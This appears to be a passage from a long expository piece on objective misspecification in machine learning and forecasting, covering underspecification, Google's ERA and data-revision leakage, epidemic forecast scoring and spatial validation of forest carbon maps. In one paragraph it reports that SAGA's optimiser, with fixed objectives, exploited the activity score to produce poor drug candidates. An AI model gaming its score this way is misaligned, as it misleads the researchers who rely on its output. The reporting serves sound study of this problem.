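In the early weeks almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but neither parameter on its own. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). If almost nobody was immune at the start, the share of the population infected at that moment is 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD). The settings below all fit an epidemic that grows at a rate of 0.1 per day:

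| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth rate | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 30% |

In a city of a million people, that is the difference between about 15,000 and 300,000 people infected at once. D'Amour and colleagues generated an epidemic from these equations and fitted the parameters to its early weeks. Two settings that matched the data equally well gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which setting the fitting program returned depended on its starting guess for D.

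The target in this example is exactly what planners want to know, the data contain no errors, and the equations are true. Holding back some of the early days as a test would not help, because every setting in the table predicts those days equally well. Epidemiologists address the problem with other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus (which helps to determine D) and how often people meet (which helps to determine β). Waiting for the curve to bend would also resolve the problem, but it might then be too late to find more beds.

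Training the same model several times from different random starting points can help distinguish underspecification from a wrong target. If the target is wrong, accurate models will tend to share the same fault. For example, very different models of pneumonia deaths all learned that asthma lowers risk, because patients with asthma died less often in the records. If the task is underspecified, the models' predictions will differ on cases unlike the training data.

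D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2021) ran this test on several kinds of model in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*. They trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting point and the order of the data. The classifiers did almost equally well on standard images, but their scores varied far more on some sets of blurred or pixelated ones. Similarly, in models that detect eye disease, the seed made more difference on photographs from a new type of camera than the standard tests would have suggested. The team also built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from slightly different sets of genetic variants. How well a model did on British people had a correlation of only 0.135 with how well it did on people from other backgrounds.

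The remedy is to add the missing requirement to the task specification and test for it, for instance by scoring models on each type of camera. A developer has to know which cameras clinics use before writing such a test, and D'Amour and Heller say this work often needs domain expertise. Agreement among models trained from different seeds doesn't show that the target is right, since the pneumonia models agreed too.

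### Systems that search for the best score

Recent systems have automated much of the search. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which uses a language model to write a program for a scientific task. The system runs and scores the program. It then picks one of the programs tried so far, balancing high scores against exploring new directions, and has the language model rewrite it. In the paper's COVID-19 experiment, each run tried 2,000 programs.

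Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance* describes ERA's input as "a well-defined problem and a means of evaluation". Supplying these takes a lot of human work. In one task, ERA had to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories without erasing real biological differences. Other researchers had already agreed on 13 metrics for this. The Google team picked a separate dataset for the search so that ERA would not overfit to the benchmark, and supplied summaries of published methods. They also left out one published method because it used the cell-type labels that define some of the metrics. With this preparation, 40 of the 87 methods ERA produced beat every published method on the public leaderboard.

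The COVID-19 experiment shows what can happen when part of the specification is wrong. ERA's models forecast weekly hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories over the 2024–25 season. Their average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many expert teams. But officials often correct early admission counts as late reports arrive, and the Google team used the counts as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season. ERA's models could therefore learn from corrected figures, while the teams behind the ensemble had only the figures available at the time.

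Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the latest count later changed. ERA and the ensemble did equally well when the count changed by 1% or less, but ERA's error score was 31% lower than the ensemble's when it changed by more than 25%. One week at the end of December, when holiday reporting is unreliable, accounted for 28% of ERA's total advantage. They conclude that leakage from data revisions explains virtually all of ERA's improvement.

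No amount of searching could have exposed this fault, because every program ERA wrote had the same corrected counts and the score rewarded using them. People found it, and knew where to look because they had worked with epidemic data. The system itself was capable. Google entered a revised version in live forecasting for the 2025–26 season, when nobody could have seen the corrected figures, and Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leaderboards for all three diseases it covered. (The revised version also combined several models, so the two seasons are not a clean comparison.)

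Human knowledge helped differently in a zebrafish study that Google Research (2026) describes. ERA had to work out how a simulated fish brain turns moving stripes into swimming. When researchers gave it the brain's wiring diagram, it recovered the simulation's real mechanism, and its circuits also worked on new patterns of stripes. Like independent evidence about D in an epidemic, the diagram ruled out models that fit the data for the wrong reasons.

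Many of these systems depend on people to specify the objective. *EurekAgent* (2026) describes a family of them, including FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which an automatic evaluator guides the search. Other systems have started to revise the objective as well. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026), a language model writes new objectives meant to better estimate the research goal.

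The best evidence that this can work comes from Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*. They used their system, SAGA, to design antibiotics. Its optimiser alone, with fixed objectives, exploited the score for predicted antibacterial activity and produced molecules that looked less like usable drugs. In the full system, language models examined the results and proposed new objectives. Without human feedback, SAGA identified that molecules with high activity scores tended to be less drug-like and often contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly, so it added a score for stability in the body. The team made 28 of SAGA's molecules and tested them on bacteria. Four strongly inhibited growth when combined with a substance that helps drugs get into bacterial cells, and one of these also had little toxicity to human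 cells at its effective dose.

Software can already help choose a target. People still gave SAGA its goal, its first objectives and the criteria for judging candidates. They could also test molecules on bacteria in a laboratory, which measured what they wanted fairly directly. A health agency has no such test for whether a forecast target will keep patients safe next winter, so a system that revised its own target would have much less evidence to correct its mistakes.

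### Boge's epistemic alignment problem

In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, the philosopher Florian Boge asks whether science has its own version of the alignment problem. Boge distinguishes final values, which researchers hold for their own sake, such as truth, knowledge or understanding, from the means to them, such as simplicity or accurate prediction. The epistemic alignment problem is to make a model's objective match the final value that matters most in a given piece of research.

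At level one, researchers knowingly give the model a different objective. Boge's example is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists also want to know which forces fold a protein and how it folds so quickly. AlphaFold2's loss function mainly measures how far the predicted atoms are from their real positions, and none of it rewards explanation. Boge doesn't find this very troubling, because the predictions are valuable knowledge in themselves and predicting shapes was always one part of the folding problem. There is also some evidence that the model has learned something about the energy of different shapes, which could help researchers looking for a mechanism.

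At level two, the mismatch is accidental. Physicists hoped to find signs of unknown particles with autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images should rebuild strange ones badly, and early results looked promising. Then Finke and colleagues swapped the two sets of simulated images, training the network on the supposed anomalies, and the method stopped working. The original anomalies had been more complex, with more bright pixels. The squared-error loss had pushed the network to focus on bright pixels, so it was separating complex images from simple ones and would have missed a simple image of something new.

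Boge argues that only level two should really worry us, because researchers may believe they are making discoveries and can take a long time to find out otherwise. This seems right for the physics case, where good results hid the problem. But the line between the levels is less clear in practice. Aygün and colleagues stated in their methods that they had ignored later revisions to the data, yet Bracher and Funk think the team underestimated how much this mattered. A developer may also choose a proxy knowingly and then give the model to a hospital whose staff don't know about the choice, so the mismatch is as well hidden from them as the one in the physics experiment was from the researchers.

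## Epidemic planning: forecast accuracy and decision value

Health agencies publish epidemic forecasts every week and score them after the season ends, so there is a long public record of how well the forecasts do. Most scores measure accuracy. An agency that has to buy supplies or move nurses also needs to know a forecast's decision value, which is how much better its decisions turn out when it uses the forecast. The most accurate forecast may not have the most decision value, and even an accurate one is of little use if it predicts something that doesn't help the agency decide what to do.

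### Choosing what to forecast

Someone who catches flu may later appear in several records, each with its own delay and its own faults.

| Target | When it happens | What can distort the record |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | At the start | Many people never take a test, so modellers have to estimate the number |
| Reported cases | Usually within days | The count rises and falls with the amount of testing |
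| Doctor visits for flu-like illness | Usually within days | Other viruses cause the same symptoms, and some people rarely see a doctor |
| Hospital admissions | Often a week or more after infection | Some hospitals report late or not at all |
| Deaths | Often weeks after infection | Death certificates take time, and the cause may be unclear |

Events that occur later in an illness can be easier to predict. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* that models of COVID-19 deaths performed well and consistently during the pandemic, while the skill of case models varied from week to week. One likely reason is that most people who will die in the next two weeks are already ill. But a forecast of deaths comes too late for a manager who has to find beds for those patients. Hospital admissions are a compromise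 because they occur late enough to be fairly predictable and are closely related to the need for beds.

A manager planning hospital beds may not need to know which virus each patient has. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) therefore uses the combined hospital burden of flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another common respiratory virus, as its target. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* shows how much the choice of target can matter. In August 2025, CDC correctly expected the combined winter peak to be within 20% of the previous year's. The peak was 16.6 weekly hospitalisations per 100,000 people, compared with 19.5 the year before. But CDC also expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar or higher, and it fell from 4.2 to 2.0. The combined estimate was still accurate because COVID-19 accounted for only about an eighth of hospitalisations in the peak week. The outlook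 would have been useful for planning beds, but someone using it to order COVID-19 drugs might have bought twice as many as they needed.

### Google Flu Trends

For years, the usual measure of flu in the United States was the share of doctor visits for "influenza-like illness", roughly a fever with a cough or sore throat. CDC collects this figure from clinics, with a delay of one to two weeks. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same figure from internet searches with a delay of about a day. Its developers compared the 50 million most common searches with CDC's data from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best.

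*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google Flu Trends estimates with ten seasons of official records. The original model picked up only about 3% of the extra illness that the CDC recorded in the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. Google then revised the model, but in the winter of 2012–13 the new version estimated that flu-like illness peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the recorded peak was 6.1%.

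R², a common measure of fit, would have hidden both failures. It is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with another can account for. Google's national estimates had an R² of 0.91 with the official figures during the wave they missed, and 0.90 during the winter they exaggerated. The estimates rose and fell at about the right times but by the wrong amounts. R² does not penalise that error, even though a hospital needs the amounts to decide how many beds to open.

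Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits may have changed, and that the later epidemics differed from the earlier ones in timing, location and the ages of the people affected. The target was also a proxy for flu, because many people with flu-like symptoms have some other virus and many people with flu never see a doctor. Searches were another proxy, since people may look up flu because they have seen it on the news.

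Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, argue that Google could have avoided most of the error by regularly recalibrating its model against CDC's reports. Google ended the service in 2015 without giving a reason. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the service's bad reputation is probably undeserved, because the best-known criticism followed a season with unusually large errors. Even so, New York City already had another source of quick data, the patient records that its health department collected from emergency departments with a delay of about a day.

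### The move to hospital admissions

CDC has invited outside teams to forecast flu since 2013, in a project now called FluSight. In the 2021–22 season, the teams began forecasting a new target, laboratory-confirmed flu admissions. Laboratory tests exclude other viruses, and admissions bear more directly on the decisions that *About Flu Forecasting*, a CDC page, lists for the forecasts to inform, such as where to send antiviral drugs, staff and beds. At the same time, CDC switched to a reporting system that counted flu patients in hospital more completely.

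The disadvantage of a new target is its short history. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season, compared with 12 of 18 in the second. The record also has a gap because the government paused mandatory hospital reporting from May to October 2024. Frutos and colleagues had to exclude forecasts for weeks after the pause began.

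Lessons from forecasting doctor visits may not apply to forecasting hospital admissions. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that statistical models generally predicted doctor visits better than other types of model did, but were not consistently better at predicting admissions. The project also changed its scoring method, which may explain part of the difference. Doctor visits remain a useful target elsewhere. RespiCast, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, forecasts flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries (*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, 2025).

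### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast describes the probable outcome, Y, taking into account whatever people are likely to do. A scenario projection assumes a stated condition, such as a government closing schools, and describes Y(a), the outcome under that policy a. MADMC's *Comparative guide to influenza modeling tools* (2026), from the University of Minnesota, gives a typical time range of one to four weeks for forecasts and months to years for scenario models.

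Suppose a model projects 5,000 admissions a week if schools stay open. The government closes them, and admissions reach only 2,000. The projection may have been right and the closures effective, or the projection may have been far too high and the closures useless. The observed admissions don't show which is true, because nobody observed what would have happened with schools open. A forecast of admissions with schools closed would be much easier to check, since it could be compared directly with the 2,000 observed.

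The condition can also be an event other than a policy, such as the emergence of a new variant. In August 2025 CDC published two COVID-19 scenarios for the coming winter, one in which a new variant partly escaped people's immunity and one in which none did. By May 2026 no such variant had become common. CDC concluded that its scenarios had overestimated the size of the winter peak but had been useful for its timing. Their median date for the peak was 10 January, about a week after it occurred. The peak may have been smaller than projected because a large summer wave left more people immune, the variants became milder, or hospitals did less testing. The size of the error also depends on the data source. CDC fitted its model mostly to admissions inferred from emergency department visits, and these estimates later diverged from the admissions that hospitals reported.

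Policymakers often need projections despite these difficulties. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 143 people from 46 countries about their use of COVID-19 forecasts, which in this study include projections. The information respondents named most often was the projected effect of interventions (65%), followed by the epidemic's peak (64%). A model that forecasts well two weeks ahead may still fail to predict either one, because early case counts can fit epidemics with very different peaks.

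### The weighted interval score

Forecasters usually give ranges as well as a best guess. An 80% prediction interval, for example, should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several such ranges into one number. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains the score in detail, and *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting with wastewater data, calls it the "de facto standard" in the field.

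Take an interval that runs from l to u and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its score is:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster pays for a wide interval and also pays for a miss. The WIS combines n intervals with the median forecast, m. If the outcome is y:

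WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] / (n + ½)

With no intervals, this is the absolute error. As an example with one interval, suppose two teams both forecast a median of 100 admissions. The cautious team's 80% interval runs from 70 to 140, and the confident team's runs from 90 to 110.

| Actual admissions | Cautious team's WIS | Confident team's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
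| 150 | 28.0 | 44.7 |

The confident team does better if the outcome is close to 100 and much worse if it isn't. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many teams, asks each for a median and 11 intervals.

The WIS is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Until 2018–19, FluSight used a score that gave full credit for near misses, because small errors make little practical difference. This made the score improper. If a forecaster thinks that 10, 11 and 12 admissions are equally likely, and gets full credit for anything within one of the true number, they would score best by claiming to be certain of 11.

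Proper scores can still rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital bed need when 190 patients turn up. The first has an average of 60 and a wide spread, while the second has an average of 80 and a narrower spread. The first does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, because it made 190 slightly less improbable. The second does better on the WIS because more of its predictions were close to 190. Someone who provided enough beds to leave only a 5% forecast chance of a shortage would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Bracher and colleagues suggest choosing a score based on the consequences of different kinds of error.

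CDC ranks FluSight models by relative weighted interval score (WIS), which compares each model's score with that of a baseline that repeats the latest count. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) ranks its own ensemble 7th of 39 models. The ensemble beat the baseline in every state, but its national intervals missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Hospitals most need to open or close beds at those turning points, so a forecast can have a good average score for the season and still fail in the weeks that matter most.

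### How much to stock

Suppose a hospital orders x units of a supply before it knows the need, Y. Each unit costs C, and each unit of unmet need causes a loss of L. The total loss is:

C × x + L × max(0, Y − x)

Ordering one more unit costs C for certain. It saves L only if the need turns out to be greater than x, which happens with probability P(Y > x). The hospital should therefore keep ordering as long as L × P(Y > x) is greater than C, and stop when they are equal. At that point P(Y > x) = C/L, so:

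P(Y ≤ x) = 1 − C/L

The best order is the 1 − C/L quantile of the forecast, the number that has a probability of 1 − C/L of being enough. This is the 90% quantile if a shortage costs ten times as much as a unit, and the median if it costs twice as much. If a unit costs more than a shortage, the hospital should order nothing. An official who passes on only the median has therefore assumed, perhaps without realising it, that a shortage costs twice as much as a unit.

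In the example with 190 patients, suppose that each missing bed adds 20 times as much loss as preparing one. The best number of beds to prepare is then the forecast's 95% quantile, so a manager would prepare 118 beds using the first forecast and 128 using the second. If preparing one bed counts as a loss of 1, the total loss is 118 + 20 × 72 = 1,558 with the first forecast and 128 + 20 × 62 = 1,368 with the second. For this manager and this outcome, the forecast with the better WIS was also the more useful one.

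The ratio matters most when the forecast is uncertain. In early December 2026, the CDC forecast between 14,200 and 53,300 US flu admissions for the week ending 19 December. The upper figure is almost four times the lower. Two agencies could trust this forecast and reasonably prepare for very different numbers, because a shortage would harm one more than the other.

With 11 intervals and a median, the WIS amounts to an average of scores for 23 quantiles, each of which is the right one for a different ratio of C to L. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) points out that statisticians chose the usual weights to approximate an older score, not to fit any public health decision. The average is reasonable if many people with different costs will use the forecast. A hospital that knows its own costs could learn more from the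 score for the quantile that matches its ratio of C to L.

A narrower score can also hide a serious problem. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models' forecasts in areas such as epidemics, where growth can be explosive and then suddenly change. More capable models appeared better when the researchers scored only the probability of passing one conventional threshold, but the same forecasts appeared worse when the score also covered the extreme outcomes that overwhelm hospitals.

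### Building a score from a decision

Gerding and colleagues wanted to measure decision value more directly. Their method works for any decision whose consequences people can express as a numerical loss:

1. Write down the loss from each possible action under each possible outcome.
2. Find the action with the lowest expected loss, assuming that the forecast is correct.
3. Wait for the outcome, and score the forecast by the loss that this action would have caused.

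Every score built this way is proper. A forecaster who believes a forecast F expects the lowest loss from the best action under F, so reporting a different forecast cannot lead to an action that the forecaster expects to be better.

They applied the method to an agency dividing K units of a resource, such as ventilators, among several places. If place i receives xᵢ units and needs yᵢ, the loss in step 1 is L times the total unmet need, which is the sum of max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) over all places.

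The agency can solve step 2 by giving every place the same probability of running short. Suppose place A has a 30% chance of running short and place B has a 10% chance. Moving one unit from B to A has about a 30% chance of preventing a one-unit shortage and about a 10% chance of causing one, so the agency should move it. It should keep moving units until the two probabilities are equal. Each place then gets the same quantile of its own forecast, with the quantile level set so that the amounts add up to K.

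In step 3, the researchers subtract the shortage that nobody could have avoided, even with perfect foresight:

allocation score = L × [sum of max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, total need − K)]

The best possible score is zero. Their example has two places, with average forecast needs of 1 and 4. Both forecasts follow an exponential distribution, a lopsided curve in which small values are the most likely. Any quantile of an exponential distribution is proportional to its average, so the best division is always one to four. The actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10. With L equal to 1, the scores are:

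| | 5 units available | 10 units available |
|---|---|---|
| Division under the forecast | 1 and 4 | 2 and 8 |
| Chance of running short in each place, under the forecast | 37% | 14% |
| Unmet need | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Unmet need with perfect foresight | 6 | 1 |
| Allocation score | 0 | 1 |

With 5 units, the forecast was badly wrong about the second place, but this did no harm because every unit still went to someone who needed it. With 10 units, one went unused in the first place while the second did not have enough. The score tends to be highest when supply is close to total need, because a misplaced unit matters most then.

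A forecast with averages of 2 and 8 would lead to the same divisions and get the same scores. An agency dividing a fixed supply needs to know how the places compare, and it makes no difference if every forecast is too low by the same proportion.

### The test during the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts submitted to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the winter of 2021–22, when the Omicron variant first spread through the United States. They assumed that each newly admitted patient needed one unit of a resource and that the country had 15,000 units to divide among the states and Washington, DC. That supply was too small at the peak of the wave and more than enough before and after it. For each model, they divided the units according to its forecasts of admissions 14 days ahead.

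The forecasts for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, show how the two scores can rank models differently. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but only the eighth-best allocation score. Its predictions were close to the actual numbers in many states, but following them would have sent too many units to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too few to Florida and California. CU-select consistently predicted too few admissions and came fourth on WIS, but it had the best allocation score because it was better at predicting how the states would compare.

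One week is weak evidence about a model. USC-SI_kJalpha had the best WIS for 3 January and the worst over the full period. For nine models, the researchers could average the scores over 13 weeks. They also scored a division of the units by population, which needs no forecast at all. These are some of the results:

| Method | Average allocation score | Rank on WIS | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
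| Hub's main ensemble | 389 | 2 | 70 |
| Division by population | 464 | None | None |
| Hub's trained ensemble | 483 | 4 | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 3 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 1 | 67 |
| Baseline that repeats the latest count | 594 | 5 | 93 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 9 | 155 |

The rankings were broadly similar, and the same four models came top on both scores. But only the hub's main ensemble did better than dividing the units by population, with 16% less avoidable unmet need. This comparison could not have been made with the WIS, because dividing by population produces no forecast to score. Agencies that want to know whether forecasting helps should compare it with what they would do without it.

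The results also depend on the supply. Rankings for 3 January were fairly stable across supply levels, but some models changed rank. USC-SI_kJalpha came third of ten with 15,000 units and seventh when the researchers averaged over supplies from 200 to 60,000.

### What the allocation score leaves out

Nobody divided 15,000 units this way, and no real resource matches new admissions one for one. Most people in hospital don't need a ventilator, for example, so a realistic version would also have to model who does. The test shows that rankings can change with the decision, but it doesn't show that any agency would have made better decisions with a different model.

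The method also assumes that sending a resource somewhere does not change the need there. That assumption is reasonable for beds, oxygen and ventilators, which help people who are already ill. It fails for vaccines, because a state that receives more doses should later have fewer patients. The agency would then have to predict need under each possible division of the doses, a what-if problem that Gerding and colleagues deliberately leave out.

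Total unmet need does not account for fairness either. The score is the same whether 100 patients lack a ventilator in one state or two patients lack one in each of fifty states. It also assumes a fixed supply, although an agency might be able to move money from elsewhere and buy more.

A score that suits one decision may mislead people who face another. The forecasts with averages of 1 and 4 always get the same allocation score as those with averages of 2 and 8. But if the second place bought its own supplies and wanted a 90% chance of having enough, it would buy about 9 units under the forecast with an average of 4 and about 18 under the one with an average of 8. An agency that judged forecasters only by allocation scores would have no reason to prefer either one, even if one led hospitals to buy twice what they needed.

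Scoring forecasts by a rule that the forecasters didn't know about is also a problem. The teams had submitted 23 quantiles, so the researchers had to fill in the rest of each forecast to calculate the divisions. They show that this procedure would have been proper if the hub had announced it in advance, but is improper when applied afterwards. A hub could avoid the problem by publishing the rule and asking teams to submit their recommended divisions.

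These are good reasons not to replace the WIS with the allocation score, and Gerding and colleagues propose using decision-based scores alongside the usual ones. Some uses of forecasts, such as keeping the public informed, may have no sensible numerical loss. For the others, someone has to find out how much harm shortages and surpluses cause, usually by asking the people who deal with them.

### How agencies use and score forecasts

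Officials' decisions are often simpler than the forecasts they receive. In interviews with Christen and colleagues, policymakers described yes-or-no choices, such as whether to order more tests or approve a vaccine purchase. Others made local decisions, with officials in Malawi using forecasts to choose where to put treatment centres and officials in Madagascar using daily forecasts to move ambulances.

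The reasoning about stock also works for a yes-or-no choice. If acting costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth acting when the probability of that loss is greater than C/L. For example, if extra tests cost $1 million and a shortage would cost $5 million, an official should order the tests when the chance of a shortage is above 20%. A forecast of 15% when the true chance is 25% would lead the official to skip tests that are worth ordering. A forecast of 60% when the true chance is 90% is further off, but the official would still correctly order the tests.

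This approach requires officials to use probabilities, and many don't find them helpful. In high-income countries, 72% of respondents said a clear statement of uncertainty gave them confidence in a forecast, compared with 23% in low-income countries. These exact figures are not very reliable, because only 13 people from low-income countries answered that question, and the researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and asked them to recall events from years earlier. Interviewees from poorer countries said they relied more on whether they trusted the source and could talk to an expert. In Iceland, decision-makers wanted to know whether things would be twice as bad, half as bad or about the same.

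Despite these findings, CDC's evaluation of the 2025–26 season still ranks models mainly by relative weighted interval score (WIS). It also reports how often the prediction intervals contained the outcome. The UK Health Security Agency separately scores forecasts of the direction of admissions, which relates more closely to a choice someone might make.

The choice of score can also affect the forecasts that officials see. Frutos and colleagues tested ensembles that gave more weight to models with a better recent WIS. One version, which averaged the models using weights from the previous two weeks, had a national WIS 20% lower than that of CDC's unweighted ensemble in 2024–25 (lower is better), but 2.3 times as high in 2022–23. The researchers suggest that the unweighted ensemble may remain the better choice until an alternative does well consistently.

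Agencies mostly rely on ensembles, so the model with the most accurate individual forecasts may not be the most useful one to add. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that forecasting projects mainly reward individual accuracy, which encourages teams to make small improvements to similar models. It recommends publishing how much each model improves the ensemble, so that a team with a new source of data gets credit even if its own forecasts are mediocre.

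*Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* recommends that future evaluations link forecasts to thresholds such as expected bed demand or the point at which a hospital calls in more staff. Its own tests used single-number forecasts, so probabilities would have to be added first. If a hospital has 100 beds and the forecast is 90 patients, the chance of running out of beds could be 5% or 40%, and the manager might call in more staff only if it were 40%.

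## Environmental assessment: satellite maps and animal counts

People who map a forest's carbon may never learn the true amount for most of the map, because nobody goes there to measure it, whereas epidemic forecasters find out within weeks how many patients arrived. Poverty maps and estimates of animal numbers have the same problem as carbon maps. Governments still rely on maps like these. In *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice*, Koldasbayeva, Tregubova and colleagues (2023) mention flood-risk maps that support a European directive, maps of where invasive species could live in the United States, and global maps that help countries report greenhouse gases under the Paris Agreement.

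### From field plots to a map

Suppose a government wants to know how much carbon its forests store. The usual target is aboveground biomass, the weight of the trees above the soil, in tonnes per hectare. Nobody can weigh a forest, so field crews identify the trees in small plots and measure their trunks, and researchers convert those measurements into biomass. The label is therefore already an estimate. Developers then make the map in four steps:

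1. Divide the region into squares, often 1 km wide, and average the plots within each square.
2. Collect inputs for every square, with or without plots, such as rainfall, slope and the light that satellites record from the treetops.
3. Train a model on the squares that have plots.
4. Use the model to fill in all the other squares.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, followed these steps with an unusually large dataset. They used logging companies' inventories of 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots across five central African countries. The average error in a plot's estimated biomass was about 15%. After they removed squares with too few plots or with recent forest loss, 28,225 squares remained. Their model used 36 inputs and was a random forest, which averages the predictions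 of many decision trees.

According to Ploton and colleagues, MODIS, the satellite sensor they used, becomes uninformative above roughly 100 tonnes per hectare. Past that point, dense and very dense forests look much the same from above. The forests in their data averaged 296 tonnes per hectare.

Neighbouring squares also tend to resemble each other, because they share soils, weather and a history of logging or farming. This is called spatial autocorrelation. In the central African data, biomass was correlated between squares up to about 120 km apart, and the inputs were correlated over roughly 250 to 500 km.

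### Testing the forest model near and far from its data

Mapmakers commonly test a model by cross-validation. They split the labelled squares at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. But field plots come in clusters, so a randomly chosen test square usually has training squares next to it.

Ploton and colleagues compared this with a spatial version, in which they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out one whole cluster at a time.

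| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths held out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model, the average predicted everywhere | None | 82.0 |

The model seems to explain more than half the variation in biomass on the random test, but it does barely better on the spatial test than predicting the average everywhere.

They also tested single squares after deleting all training squares within a certain radius of each one. R² was about 0.50 with nothing deleted, about 0.15 with a 50 km radius, and almost zero beyond 100 km.

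To find out what the inputs contributed, the team trained another model on only each square's coordinates. It did about as well as the full model at every radius. They also used the satellite and climate inputs to predict where each square was, and got within about 25 km. The full model had apparently used these inputs to infer roughly where each square was, which let it give the square a value similar to its neighbours'.

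The same thing may have happened in other well-known maps. One global map of nematodes (tiny soil worms) had an R² of 0.86 using 73 inputs, but Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 using only coordinates.

This could help explain why two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, even though both had good validation scores. Ploton and colleagues suspect that random validation hid the problem, but they could not check because the reference data were not public. They claim only that the maps may be no better than simple interpolation between the measured places, not that they must be wrong. They also acknowledge that MODIS data might be more informative if used differently, for instance by including seasonal changes.

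### The case for probability samples

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that spatial validation answers the wrong question. A map with N squares has a definite accuracy, whether or not anyone knows it:

root mean squared error = √[(1/N) × sum of (predicted − true)² over all N squares]

The best way to estimate this number is with a probability sample, which works like an opinion poll. A researcher draws squares at random from the whole map, so that every square has a known, nonzero chance of selection, then sends people to measure them. Some of the chosen squares will be close to training plots, but that does not bias the result, because if a third of the map is close to training plots, about a third of the sample should be too.

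Wadoux and colleagues tested their argument on an area of the Amazon measuring 928 by 1,642 km. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any model. They drew 500 training squares, built a model, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated the procedure 500 times for each layout of the squares.

| Layout of training squares | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation | Separate probability sample |
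|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | Nearly right | Error too high | Right on average |
| Random | Nearly right | Error too high | Right on average |
| Clustered | Error too low | Error too high | Right on average |

The experiment used a modelled map as its ground truth, so the results don't show how well satellites can measure real forests. This limitation matters less for comparing validation methods, which only requires a map with realistic spatial patterns.

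The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found random cross-validation too optimistic when plots are clustered, as the central African plots were in logging concessions. Several of the same researchers contributed to a follow-up, *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), which tested five plot layouts on maps of western Europe, including one modelled on the central African plots. Random cross-validation suited evenly spread plots. For moderately clustered plots, the researchers recommend giving more weight to errors in thinly sampled areas. For the most strongly clustered layout, spatial cross-validation came closest to the true error but was still biased.

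Wadoux and colleagues also complain that Ploton's team assessed only a map's accuracy, not the relationship between biomass and the inputs. This seems a little unfair, since the comparison with the coordinates-only model is evidence about the inputs. That evidence also holds under random validation, where the two models did about equally well. Even if a probability sample had shown that the map was more accurate than the spatial test implied, the satellite data might still have added almost nothing.

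The practical objection to probability samples is their cost, since some randomly chosen squares will be days from the nearest road. Wadoux and colleagues accept that collecting a new sample isn't always feasible but point out that researchers have done it for global land-cover maps.

### Three uses of a map, three tests

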